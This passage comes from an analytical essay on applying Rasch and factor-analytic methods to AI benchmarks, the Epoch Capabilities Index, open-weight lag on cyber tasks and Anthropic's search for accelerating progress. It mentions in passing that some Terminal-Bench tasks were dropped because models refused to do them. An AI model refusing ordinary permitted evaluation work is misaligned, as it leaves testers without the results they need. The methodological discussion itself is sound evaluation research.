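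Of the 28 defective tasks, 19 were hard, so deleting all 28 would have removed many of the tasks that separate the best agents. After the repairs, some agents' scores rose by more than 10 points, while the two weakest agents did slightly worse. The ranking hardly changed, and no agent moved more than three places. DeepSeek-R1's jump on GSM8K is therefore not typical of benchmark repairs, but a 10-point rise could still carry a system over an absolute capability threshold even if its rank stays the same.

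If only the grading of an item was wrong, the tester can regrade the old attempts. If the instructions or time limit were wrong, the tester has to run the systems on the item again, which is usually possible but adds to the cost.

In version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench project gave every task eight hours, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because models refused to do the work. Removing refused tasks is understandable for a ranking of coding agents, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation those tasks may well matter most.

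### When the items are sound

Sometimes the expert reads a flagged item and finds nothing wrong with it. Deleting the item only because of its fit statistic can start a process with no natural end. Linacre (1990), in *Where Does Misfit Begin?*, imagines a test taken by 5,000 children. The analyst removes the 50 or so whose answers are so odd that the model would produce them only 1% of the time. When the analyst estimates the model again from the remaining answers, about 1% of the remaining children look odd by the new standard, and repeating the procedure mindlessly would eventually remove everyone.

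Faulty items can distort the statistics of good ones, so *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* advises removing the worst item first and rerunning the analysis before judging the others.

Many users of the Rasch model are more reluctant to delete items than its critics suggest. In *Content Validity, Construct Validity and Misfitting Items* (Bohlig, Fisher and colleagues, 1998), Trevor Bond says that poor fit means "Think again", not "Throw it out". Geoff Masters recalls in the same exchange that Bruce Choppin, who led the British work on school standards, never deleted an item on statistical grounds unless he could also see what was wrong with it.

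Jan-Eric Gustafsson had reached a similar conclusion in 1980, in *Testing and obtaining fit of data to the Rasch model*. He argued that analysts should often sort items into homogeneous groups rather than routinely exclude the ones that don't fit. He also wanted separate tests for two kinds of misfit, one where items need more than one parameter each and one where people do. Grouping helps mainly with the second kind. If the items differ only in discrimination, splitting them into subscales would wrongly suggest that they measure different skills.

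Masters gives an example in which splitting was right. Australian educators sometimes treated "oral language proficiency" as one subject, but his group's analyses showed that speaking and listening behaved as two. Reporting them separately kept every item. Hardy and colleagues similarly suggest applying their method within each topic when an AI benchmark covers several distinct skills, because it may otherwise flag too many items.

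Grouping can also solve the problem of items that depend on one another, such as the 32 steps of The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues treat those steps as one task with partial credit.

### The price of deleting two items

A hypothetical test has 20 hacking tasks. Eighteen follow one order of difficulty, and the other two require a separate skill, such as taking control of industrial machinery. System A solves 16 of the 18 and neither of the other two. System B solves 10 of the 18 and both of the other two.

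| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 items | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| The 18 items left after deletion | 16 (89%) | 10 (56%) |
| The two unusual items | 0 | 2 |

If other systems show the same pattern, the two unusual items will correlate negatively with the rest of the test, and the procedure will flag both. Suppose an expert reads them, checks the grading and finds no fault. Deleting them would make the remaining items fit better and widen A's lead from 4 items to 6. It would also remove the only sign that B can do something A cannot. A developer who saw only the remaining 18 items would think B less capable in every respect, and might release it with weaker safeguards for industrial equipment.

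The two items correlate with *each other*, which suggests that deleting them is a mistake. Unrelated grading errors would be unlikely to pick out the same systems, but a shared skill would. Keeping both items in the total would not reveal B's skill either, so the tester has to report them separately.

Two items are still weak evidence. A system with a 10% chance on each would solve both 1% of the time, so among a hundred such systems one would probably look like B by luck. The tester can rerun B on the same two tasks to see whether its success was a fluke, and write more tasks of the same kind to find out how far the skill extends. If B solves most of those too, the two misfitting items were the most informative in the test.

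## Whether AI capabilities lie on one scale

A single score would be of little use for comparing AI systems if many tasks behaved like the two in that example, but few tasks on ordinary benchmarks seem to. A system that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, and in recent studies one factor explains between half and nine-tenths of the variation in scores. But those studies mostly cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They also mix weak systems with strong ones, which inflates the share one factor explains.

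### One large factor

Psychologists first asked this question about human abilities. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test results.

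*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and analysts usually divide it up with *principal component analysis*. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, one number per system nearly reproduces the table of scores. *Factor analysis* is similar, but it separates out the variation peculiar to each test, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains. Even random numbers produce a largest component, so analysts often compare their components with those from random data of the same size.

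Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) cites work from 2023 that found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one factor that explained about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

Newer studies all find one large factor, though their estimates of its size differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses WILD, a table of AI systems' responses. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the data behind the group's Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number.

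| Study | Data | Share of the first factor | Further factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 systems, 5 benchmarks | 90% | None above the usual cut-off |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 systems, 10 benchmarks | 75% | None |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD | Almost 70% | Up to two |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onward, systems with at least 8 scores | About half | One, borderline |

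The choice of benchmarks probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover mathematics, short programming problems and academic questions. Epoch AI's data also include video, computer games and office work on a simulated desktop. A wider mix of tasks leaves more room for systems to show different strengths.

### What the first factor leaves out

Epoch AI's second component gives positive weight to multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring systems were all Anthropic's Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's later comparison, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same profile, although two newer Claude models had almost closed the gap in mathematics.

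Krakauer looked for smaller factors by removing the first component and correlating the residuals. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had masked, but most of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each system's five residuals must add up to about zero, and a system that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. This constraint alone makes the average correlation about −1/4.

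Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). The same pairs stood out when Krakauer removed the effect of release dates instead, which forces no such pattern. But a second component was no larger than chance would produce, and the link between competition mathematics and science questions nearly vanished among the models of mid-2024.

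A small share of the variance can also hide a large difference in one skill. Suppose 38 benchmarks measured general ability and a 39th measured something unrelated. With all scores on a common scale, the 39th would contribute 1/39 of the total variance, or less than 3%, and would look like noise in a comparison with random data. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Hacking could therefore be a separate skill without much changing the first factor in the general data.

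### How the spread of ability affects correlations

Correlations between benchmarks depend on how much the systems vary in ability, as Rasch pointed out for test items. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 6 to 16 because both increase with age, but the two are barely correlated among ten-year-olds.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a system's score on each benchmark is its general ability plus a specific skill that only that benchmark measures. Let V be the variance of general ability and S the variance of each specific skill, and suppose that the skills are unrelated to general ability and to each other. Each score then has variance V + S. Two benchmarks share only general ability, so their covariance is V. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

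r = V / (V + S)

If every pair of benchmarks has this correlation, r, the first principal component of K benchmarks accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. The last row of the table also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

| | Weak and strong systems | Frontier systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of general ability (V) | 9 | 1 |
| Variance of each specific skill (S) | 1 | 1 |
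| Correlation between two benchmarks | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of the first component, four benchmarks | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Chance that two random systems have the same order on both benchmarks | 86% | 67% |

Specific skills vary by the same amount in both columns, and only the range of general ability differs. Yet among frontier systems, the two benchmarks rank a pair of systems in opposite orders a third of the time.

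Krakauer reports a very similar drop. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. He suggests that newer models have become more specialised, which may be right, but the table shows that a narrower range of ability could produce almost the same numbers with no change in specialisation. Four models are also too few to establish either explanation, and Krakauer says the apparent second factor cannot be confirmed.

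With more models, comparing covariances could distinguish the two explanations. If the variance that benchmarks share (V) and the variance they don't (S) are both 9, the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, just as when both are 1, but the covariance is 9 instead of 1. A fall in covariance would be evidence of a narrower range of ability, while a rise in S would be evidence of specialisation. This works only on benchmarks that are still hard for the best systems, because scores near 100% bunch together whatever the systems' abilities.

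In most studies, differences in release date widen the range of ability among the systems tested. Krakauer found that a steady trend over time explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of his five benchmarks. After he removed it, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so newer systems being better at everything doesn't fully explain the general factor. But removing the trend doesn't account for differences in size and cost, which can be large even among systems released in the same month.

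Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks has scores for systems from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Another covers only systems released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of the other benchmarks.

This matters for safety decisions because developers usually compare a new model with its recent predecessors or closest rivals. A correlation calculated across six years of models will make them too confident that a model with a lower general score is also weaker at the dangerous task.

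### Items, benchmarks and domains

Two benchmarks can be highly correlated even when the items inside them are only weakly correlated. Suppose one general ability contributes a variance of 1 to every item's score, and everything else, including luck, contributes 9. Two items then have a correlation of only 0.1. Averaging 81 items reduces that other variance to 9/81, or about 0.11, so two benchmarks of 81 items each have a correlation of 0.9. A few items that require a separate skill could easily go unnoticed in such averages.

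To find them, an analyst needs a record of which system solved which item. Researchers have such records for many public benchmarks and use them to flag suspicious items, as the previous section described. For dangerous capabilities, they often have only averages. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives average success rates on 70 short hacking tasks, only eight of which are at expert level. Outsiders cannot tell from an average whether the tasks form a scale, or whether two systems with the same average solved the same tasks.

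Testers have good reasons to keep dangerous tasks secret, since a published task could help attackers or end up in a model's training data. But a Rasch analysis needs only a table of which models passed each task, and the table can identify tasks by anonymous numbers without including their text.

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. This suggests that the subject matters only a little, at least across the range of systems Epoch AI included. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the general index vary more, from 0.46 to 0.96, even though each benchmark is part of the index.

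Epoch AI has also built a cyber index, for which it added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. The index gives each model a single cyber ability score, so it assumes that abilities within the domain lie on one scale. Epoch AI publishes the underlying benchmark results, so anyone can check how well the benchmarks agree.

A combined risk score would most need evidence on whether capabilities in cyber, biology and AI research rise together, but this is where the evidence is weakest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress in several domains but measures each differently. It compares models with PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology, rates cyber tasks by the years of experience a human would need, and measures autonomy by success on software tasks that take an hour. All three have improved, but that doesn't show whether the model that is best at one is also best at the others. Epoch AI's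 indices can't show whether hacking is improving faster than mathematics, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

Whether abilities in different domains will keep rising together depends partly on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. General benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. But if a developer stopped training its models on biology and kept training them to write code, they would keep improving at biology only in the deep world. Epoch AI counts Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent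 world.

### The lag of open-weight models

*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, provide a rough check on whether cyber ability follows general ability. The best of them usually trail the best *closed* models, whose developers control access. If all capabilities lay on one scale, an open-weight model would trail by the same number of months on every test, apart from measurement error.

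On December 3, the best open-weight model on a general index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag is about twice as long for cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. The leading open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score on the cyber index as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

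The two figures are not directly comparable. They come from different indices and concern different open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only in November, after Epoch AI's comparison, and Raschka counts only closed models that were publicly available. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Measured the same way, GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind on cyber when it launched in mid-August.

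Epoch AI's general index is a better comparison for its cyber index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months on the general index, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Compared with the four-month average, the cyber lag is two or three months longer if measured to October, and at most one month longer if measured to GLM-5.3's launch.

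The lag also varies within cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind on the short hacking tasks and almost seven on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when new. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark of real software flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security tests.

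So the choice of cyber test can change the lag by more than the switch from general to cyber benchmarks does. That counts against a single scale for cyber as well as a single scale for everything. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, the important division may be between short and long tasks, and the same weakness should appear in long biology and programming projects.

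## Changing the model to fit the results

Despite the evidence against a single scale, Epoch AI and Anthropic both publish one general capability score for each AI system. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so hardly any cover the whole period from GPT-4 to today's systems, and most systems have results on only a few. To compare all the systems despite these gaps, both organisations fit a statistical model that gives each benchmark its own slope, and they keep benchmarks with unusual slopes in the data. Rasch warned against this approach. It lets them use many scattered results, but the distances between the scores depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against those results.

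### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its central formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI system has a capability, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty. This is the two-parameter model again, with a whole benchmark in place of an item and an average score in place of a chance of success. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

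An analyst can also use the formula to estimate capabilities from scores. With a slope of 1, capability minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. A score of 88% gives ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so the system is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 27% gives about −1, so the two systems are about 3 units apart.

The same arithmetic can compare systems that have no benchmark in common. Here are invented scores for three systems on two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

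| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

On the easy benchmark, B is 3 units above A. On the hard one, B is 2 units below the benchmark's difficulty and C is level with it, so C is 2 units above B and 5 above A. System B links the two benchmarks, much as shared items link two versions of an exam, so the distance from A to C depends on B's results. If B could have scored 27% on the hard benchmark but ran out of time on some tasks, the true distance is 4 units, and the same error affects every other system that took only the hard benchmark.

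Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They fitted each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The formula doesn't fix a zero or a unit for the scale, so they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

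The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and is now fitted with Bayesian methods. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best guess. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two systems have no interval, and every other system's interval describes its position relative to them. A system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since scores outside that range provide little information about its capability.

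### Steep and shallow benchmarks

Epoch AI illustrates the slopes with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A system at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a system at 150 should score 59% and 72%. So ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for the weaker system but easier for the stronger one, much like the words "red" and "drink" in Wright's vocabulary test.

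This does not prove that the data misfit the Rasch model, because, as Ho and colleagues point out, a benchmark's slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose that every item in two benchmarks has a discrimination of 1, as the Rasch model requires. All the items in the narrow benchmark have difficulty 0, while half the items in the wide one have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3.

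| Ability of the system | Narrow benchmark | Wide benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |

The average score rises far more steeply on the narrow benchmark, even though all the items fit the Rasch model and measure the same ability. Unequal slopes between benchmarks therefore do not show that the items violate Rasch's requirement. The items may still violate it, but we cannot tell from average scores alone.

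Epoch AI uses a *hierarchical* model, which treats the slopes as draws from a common distribution and also estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. When a benchmark has only a few results, the fit pulls its slope towards the typical one, but when it has many, its slope depends mostly on its own results. This protects the index from extreme slopes based on a handful of scores.

If the spread were zero, all the slopes would be equal, as in Rasch's model, so the data could in principle lead the analyst back to a single slope. Epoch AI's starting assumptions make that unlikely, because they put about 95% of the probability on a spread between 0.19 and 1.33, measured on the logarithms of the slopes. At a spread of 0.5, the middle of that range, about two-thirds of slopes are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one.

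### What the extra parameters buy

Letting the slopes vary adds only 37 parameters to the model of Ho and colleagues, which has 253 free parameters in total. The model also estimates 179 capabilities, which any model of this kind needs to do.

In return, they could use nearly all the data they had collected. They estimate that the capability of the best systems rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks each time. The median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, although dropping benchmarks at random cannot reveal a bias that most of them share.

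The single capability also predicts individual scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies train for different things, and they kept both benchmarks in the index. Rasch would have wanted to know why GeoBench did not fit with the other benchmarks before including it.

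An analyst can also use the model to look for signs that developers tune their systems to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had advertised results and from benchmarks on which none had. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Weights that depend on who took the tests

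According to Epoch AI, the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that "carry the most signal". Analysts must identify these from the systems' own scores, so the weights can change whenever new systems or benchmarks arrive. Epoch AI acknowledges that a system's value may shift slightly even if nobody retests it.

A small shift of that kind is harmless, but a gradual change in what the index measures would be more serious. Suppose an index starts with eight mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. The common scale will mostly follow mathematics, so coding scores will scatter around it and the coding benchmark will get a shallow slope. If developers then begin to care about coding and researchers publish eight new coding benchmarks, the common scale moves towards coding and the original coding benchmark's slope becomes steeper. A system that is unusually good at coding rises in the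 index without solving any more problems on the old tests.

Something like this is probably hard to avoid, since researchers tend to build benchmarks for whatever the newest systems are starting to do. A burst of progress on the index could therefore come partly from a wave of new benchmarks that suit those systems.

Ho and colleagues give a simpler example of an arbitrary weight. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them separately, its influence on the index roughly doubles, although the questions and answers are the same. A Rasch analysis of the individual items would give the same result whether they were in one file or two.

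### The assumed curve sets the intervals

The 3-unit distance between scores of 88% and 27% came from the logistic curve, and a different curve would give a different distance. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The table compares the distances under a logistic curve with slope 1 and a straight line that is equally steep at 50%.

| Change in score | Distance on the logistic curve | Distance on the straight line |
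|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 50% to 88% | 1.99 | 1.52 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.90 | 0.40 |

The choice between the logistic curve and the straight line hardly matters in the middle of the range, but it matters a great deal near the top. Going from 88% to 98% is nearly as big an advance as going from 50% to 88% on the logistic curve, but only about a quarter as big on the straight line.

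The data did not settle which curve is right. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variance in the scores and the straight line for 86.8%, and the two predicted scores that Ho and colleagues had held back about equally well. The table exaggerates the effect on the index itself, because most systems have taken several benchmarks, and a harder one can measure the gap between two systems that have both nearly mastered an easier one. Harder benchmarks help less with the most capable systems, which have few left to take.

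The difficulty extends beyond the choice between two curves. Suppose the best system's capability rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 in successive years. An analyst could relabel those values 0, 1, 4 and 9 and adjust every benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores and the order of the systems would stay the same, but steady progress would now appear to accelerate. Only the assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve rules out the second version. The wide benchmark above violates that assumption even though its items are well behaved, because its average score is nearly flat in the middle and rises faster on either side.

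The same progress can look very different on two published scales. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which are like AISI's but for software tasks. The estimates closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon. On their conversion, a steady rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows more than sevenfold every year, so a straight line on their scale becomes an exponential curve on METR's.

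Epoch AI says that the index is linear, and that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It sensibly cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. But the linearity comes from the assumed curve, so it cannot show that two 10-point rises are equally large in any other sense.

The Rasch model also assumes a logistic curve, but its unit has a clearer meaning because one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor, about 2.7. On Epoch AI's index, 10 points multiply the odds corresponding to the expected score by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. A 10-point gap between two systems therefore doesn't describe anything a tester could observe until someone specifies the benchmark.

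The order of systems depends much less on the choice of curve. If one system does better than another on nearly every benchmark, it will come out ahead whichever curve is used. Claims about *acceleration* can change with the curve, and Anthropic uses its version of the index to look for acceleration.

### Anthropic's search for acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One sign that a model has reached it would be progress accelerating so much that two years' worth happens in one. To look for this, Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's index. It introduced the index in April 2026 in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on that model's capabilities and safety.

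The data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Only a few models and evaluations linked the internal results to the public ones, so the scores are not comparable with those on the public index.

Anthropic then plotted its own models' scores against time, using each model's best configuration and leaving out models that did not advance the frontier. It split the plot at a chosen break date, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. If the index had risen by 6 points a year before the break and 15 afterwards, this *slope ratio* would be 2.5. Anthropic tried three break dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, so by this measure progress had become roughly two to four times as fast.

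Anthropic concluded that the acceleration was real but that AI had not caused it. It gave four reasons:

- Staff who had worked on the identifiable advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflected work done before Claude Mythos Preview existed, so at most it could implicate earlier models.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress would double only if that gain were roughly ten times larger.
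- Some early claims that the model had made major research contributions had shrunk when Anthropic checked them.

Anthropic says the interviews are its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

None of the four reasons addresses the possibility that the bend came partly from the measurement. Anthropic examined that separately by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index as it would have looked at each earlier release to see whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend. The bend remained, but its size varied significantly with the data and method. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths.

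Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its position depended heavily on high scores, where the logistic curve and the straight line disagree most. Anthropic computed its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Every refit used the same kind of curve, so the error bars leave out the uncertainty about which curve to use. They may also understate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmarks. With a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks produces only about half as much variation as choosing a completely new set of similar benchmarks would.

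The procedure could also raise a false alarm. Ho and colleagues tested a similar one on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but when progress was steady it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. That figure does not apply directly to Anthropic's version, which uses different data and relies on a trend that had been steady for some time. But Anthropic had only a few frontier models to fit its lines to, so the later line can depend on very few points.

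A bend of this size is not unique to Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that the frontier of its public index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The two indices share a method and many results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would give.

### How later decisions used the index

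Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason was that, in its own staff's experience, the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. The index prompted an investigation, and people then made the decision on other grounds. That is a reasonable use of such an index, because it can be useful despite occasional false alarms if somebody checks them.

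The index kept that role in later reports. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) gives the model a score of 155.5, between Claude Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Claude Mythos Preview at 158.3. Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. It left the slope ratios alone because the new model did not advance the frontier.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a score of 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, based on 40 benchmarks. This was nominally the highest score it had measured, but Claude Mythos 5, at 161.3, was statistically indistinguishable. Anthropic classed Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and again left the ratios unchanged. That choice was defensible, but a slightly different definition of the frontier would have added another point to a line with very few points.

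The index mattered a little more in this decision because Anthropic had lost an older kind of evidence. It used to give its models a set of research tasks, and failure on them was a sign that a model could not speed up research much. Recent models beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. It now looks at the index, internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, and whether the model could replace its researchers. It found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI and decided that Opus 5 had not reached the threshold.

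The near-tie between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 also shows how little one can learn about a particular danger from a general score. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Opus 4.8 produced 2, although its general score was less than 7 points below Opus 5's, comparing scores across two of Anthropic's reports. A reader who knew only the general scores would not have expected the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5, or such a large jump from Opus 4.8.

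### Several scales instead of one

An analyst who accepts that the benchmarks measure more than one ability can add a second latent scale to the model. With θ₁ and θ₂ for a system's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ for how strongly a benchmark depends on each, and d for its difficulty, the formula becomes:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Suppose θ₁ is coding and θ₂ is mathematics. The first benchmark in the table draws equally on both (a₁ = a₂ = 1, d = 2) and the second only on coding (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, d = 1).

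| System | Mixed benchmark | Coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Coding 2, mathematics 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Coding 1, mathematics 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Coding 0, mathematics 2 | 50% | 27% |

The mixed benchmark does not distinguish the three systems, but the coding benchmark does. A model with two scales describes this correctly, whereas a model with one scale would have to treat the differences as noise.

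However, the results do not determine what the two scales should be. The analyst could replace coding and mathematics with "coding plus mathematics" and "coding minus mathematics", adjust the a's, and predict exactly the same scores. The 2025 "Claudiness" analysis, described in the previous section, used nearly the same data as Ho and colleagues, with scales similar to the second pair, a general ability and a contrast between skills. Ho and colleagues cite it as an example of what a second scale could reveal, and leave a full version of their own model with several scales to future work. One obstacle is that they had only about seven scores per system, and each additional scale adds another ability to estimate from the same seven scores.

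Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering are a compromise. Epoch AI keeps the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties fixed at their values in the general index, and re-estimates each system's capability using only the benchmarks in one subject. A system that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a system with a general score of 160 would be expected to. The mathematics index shows which systems are unusually good at mathematics, but its slopes still come from a model in which mathematics is not a separate ability.

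Dividing capabilities by subject also leaves open which skills each subject includes. To judge the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most measured how well a system can build an attack on a weakness, which is a different skill from finding the weakness. An attacker needs both skills, and a cyber score based mostly on building attacks could be misleading about how well the system finds weaknesses.

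### The same data under Rasch's rule

Someone who followed Rasch's rule would not be satisfied with any of these models and would want to change the tests. The obvious first step with Epoch AI's data would be to keep only the benchmarks with similar slopes, but that would leave too little data. The average benchmark in the original data had results for about 35 of the 179 systems. If those results were scattered at random, two benchmarks would share only about seven systems. Removing half the benchmarks would leave the average system with fewer than four scores, which is below Epoch AI's minimum for inclusion.

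It would also be the wrong test, since benchmarks can have different slopes even when all their items have the same discrimination. A Rasch analysis needs item-level results. Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks lacked these results, and they recommend collecting them for a future version.

With those results, gaps in the table would matter less. No system has to attempt every item. To compare two items, testers need enough systems that attempted both and solved exactly one. They can then link easy items to hard ones through items of medium difficulty. Testers can also fill gaps by running a system again while its developer keeps it available. They could choose a few hundred items of one kind, give each system the ones near its level under the same time limit, and repair or replace the items that don't fit the model.

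This seems feasible for a narrow skill such as building exploits for browser flaws. The tester could then claim, for example, that a new system's odds of success were three times its predecessor's on every item in the set, and check that claim. The approach would not produce a general capability score. A Rasch follower would expect coding, mathematics and image questions to fail as a single test, as the omnibus intelligence test did, and would report them separately.

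Rasch's rule also wouldn't help much with measuring the most capable models. Anthropic describes the shortage of sufficiently hard benchmarks as a bottleneck, and evaluators who followed the rule would face the same shortage with stricter rules about which new items to accept.

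## Combining capability results into one risk score

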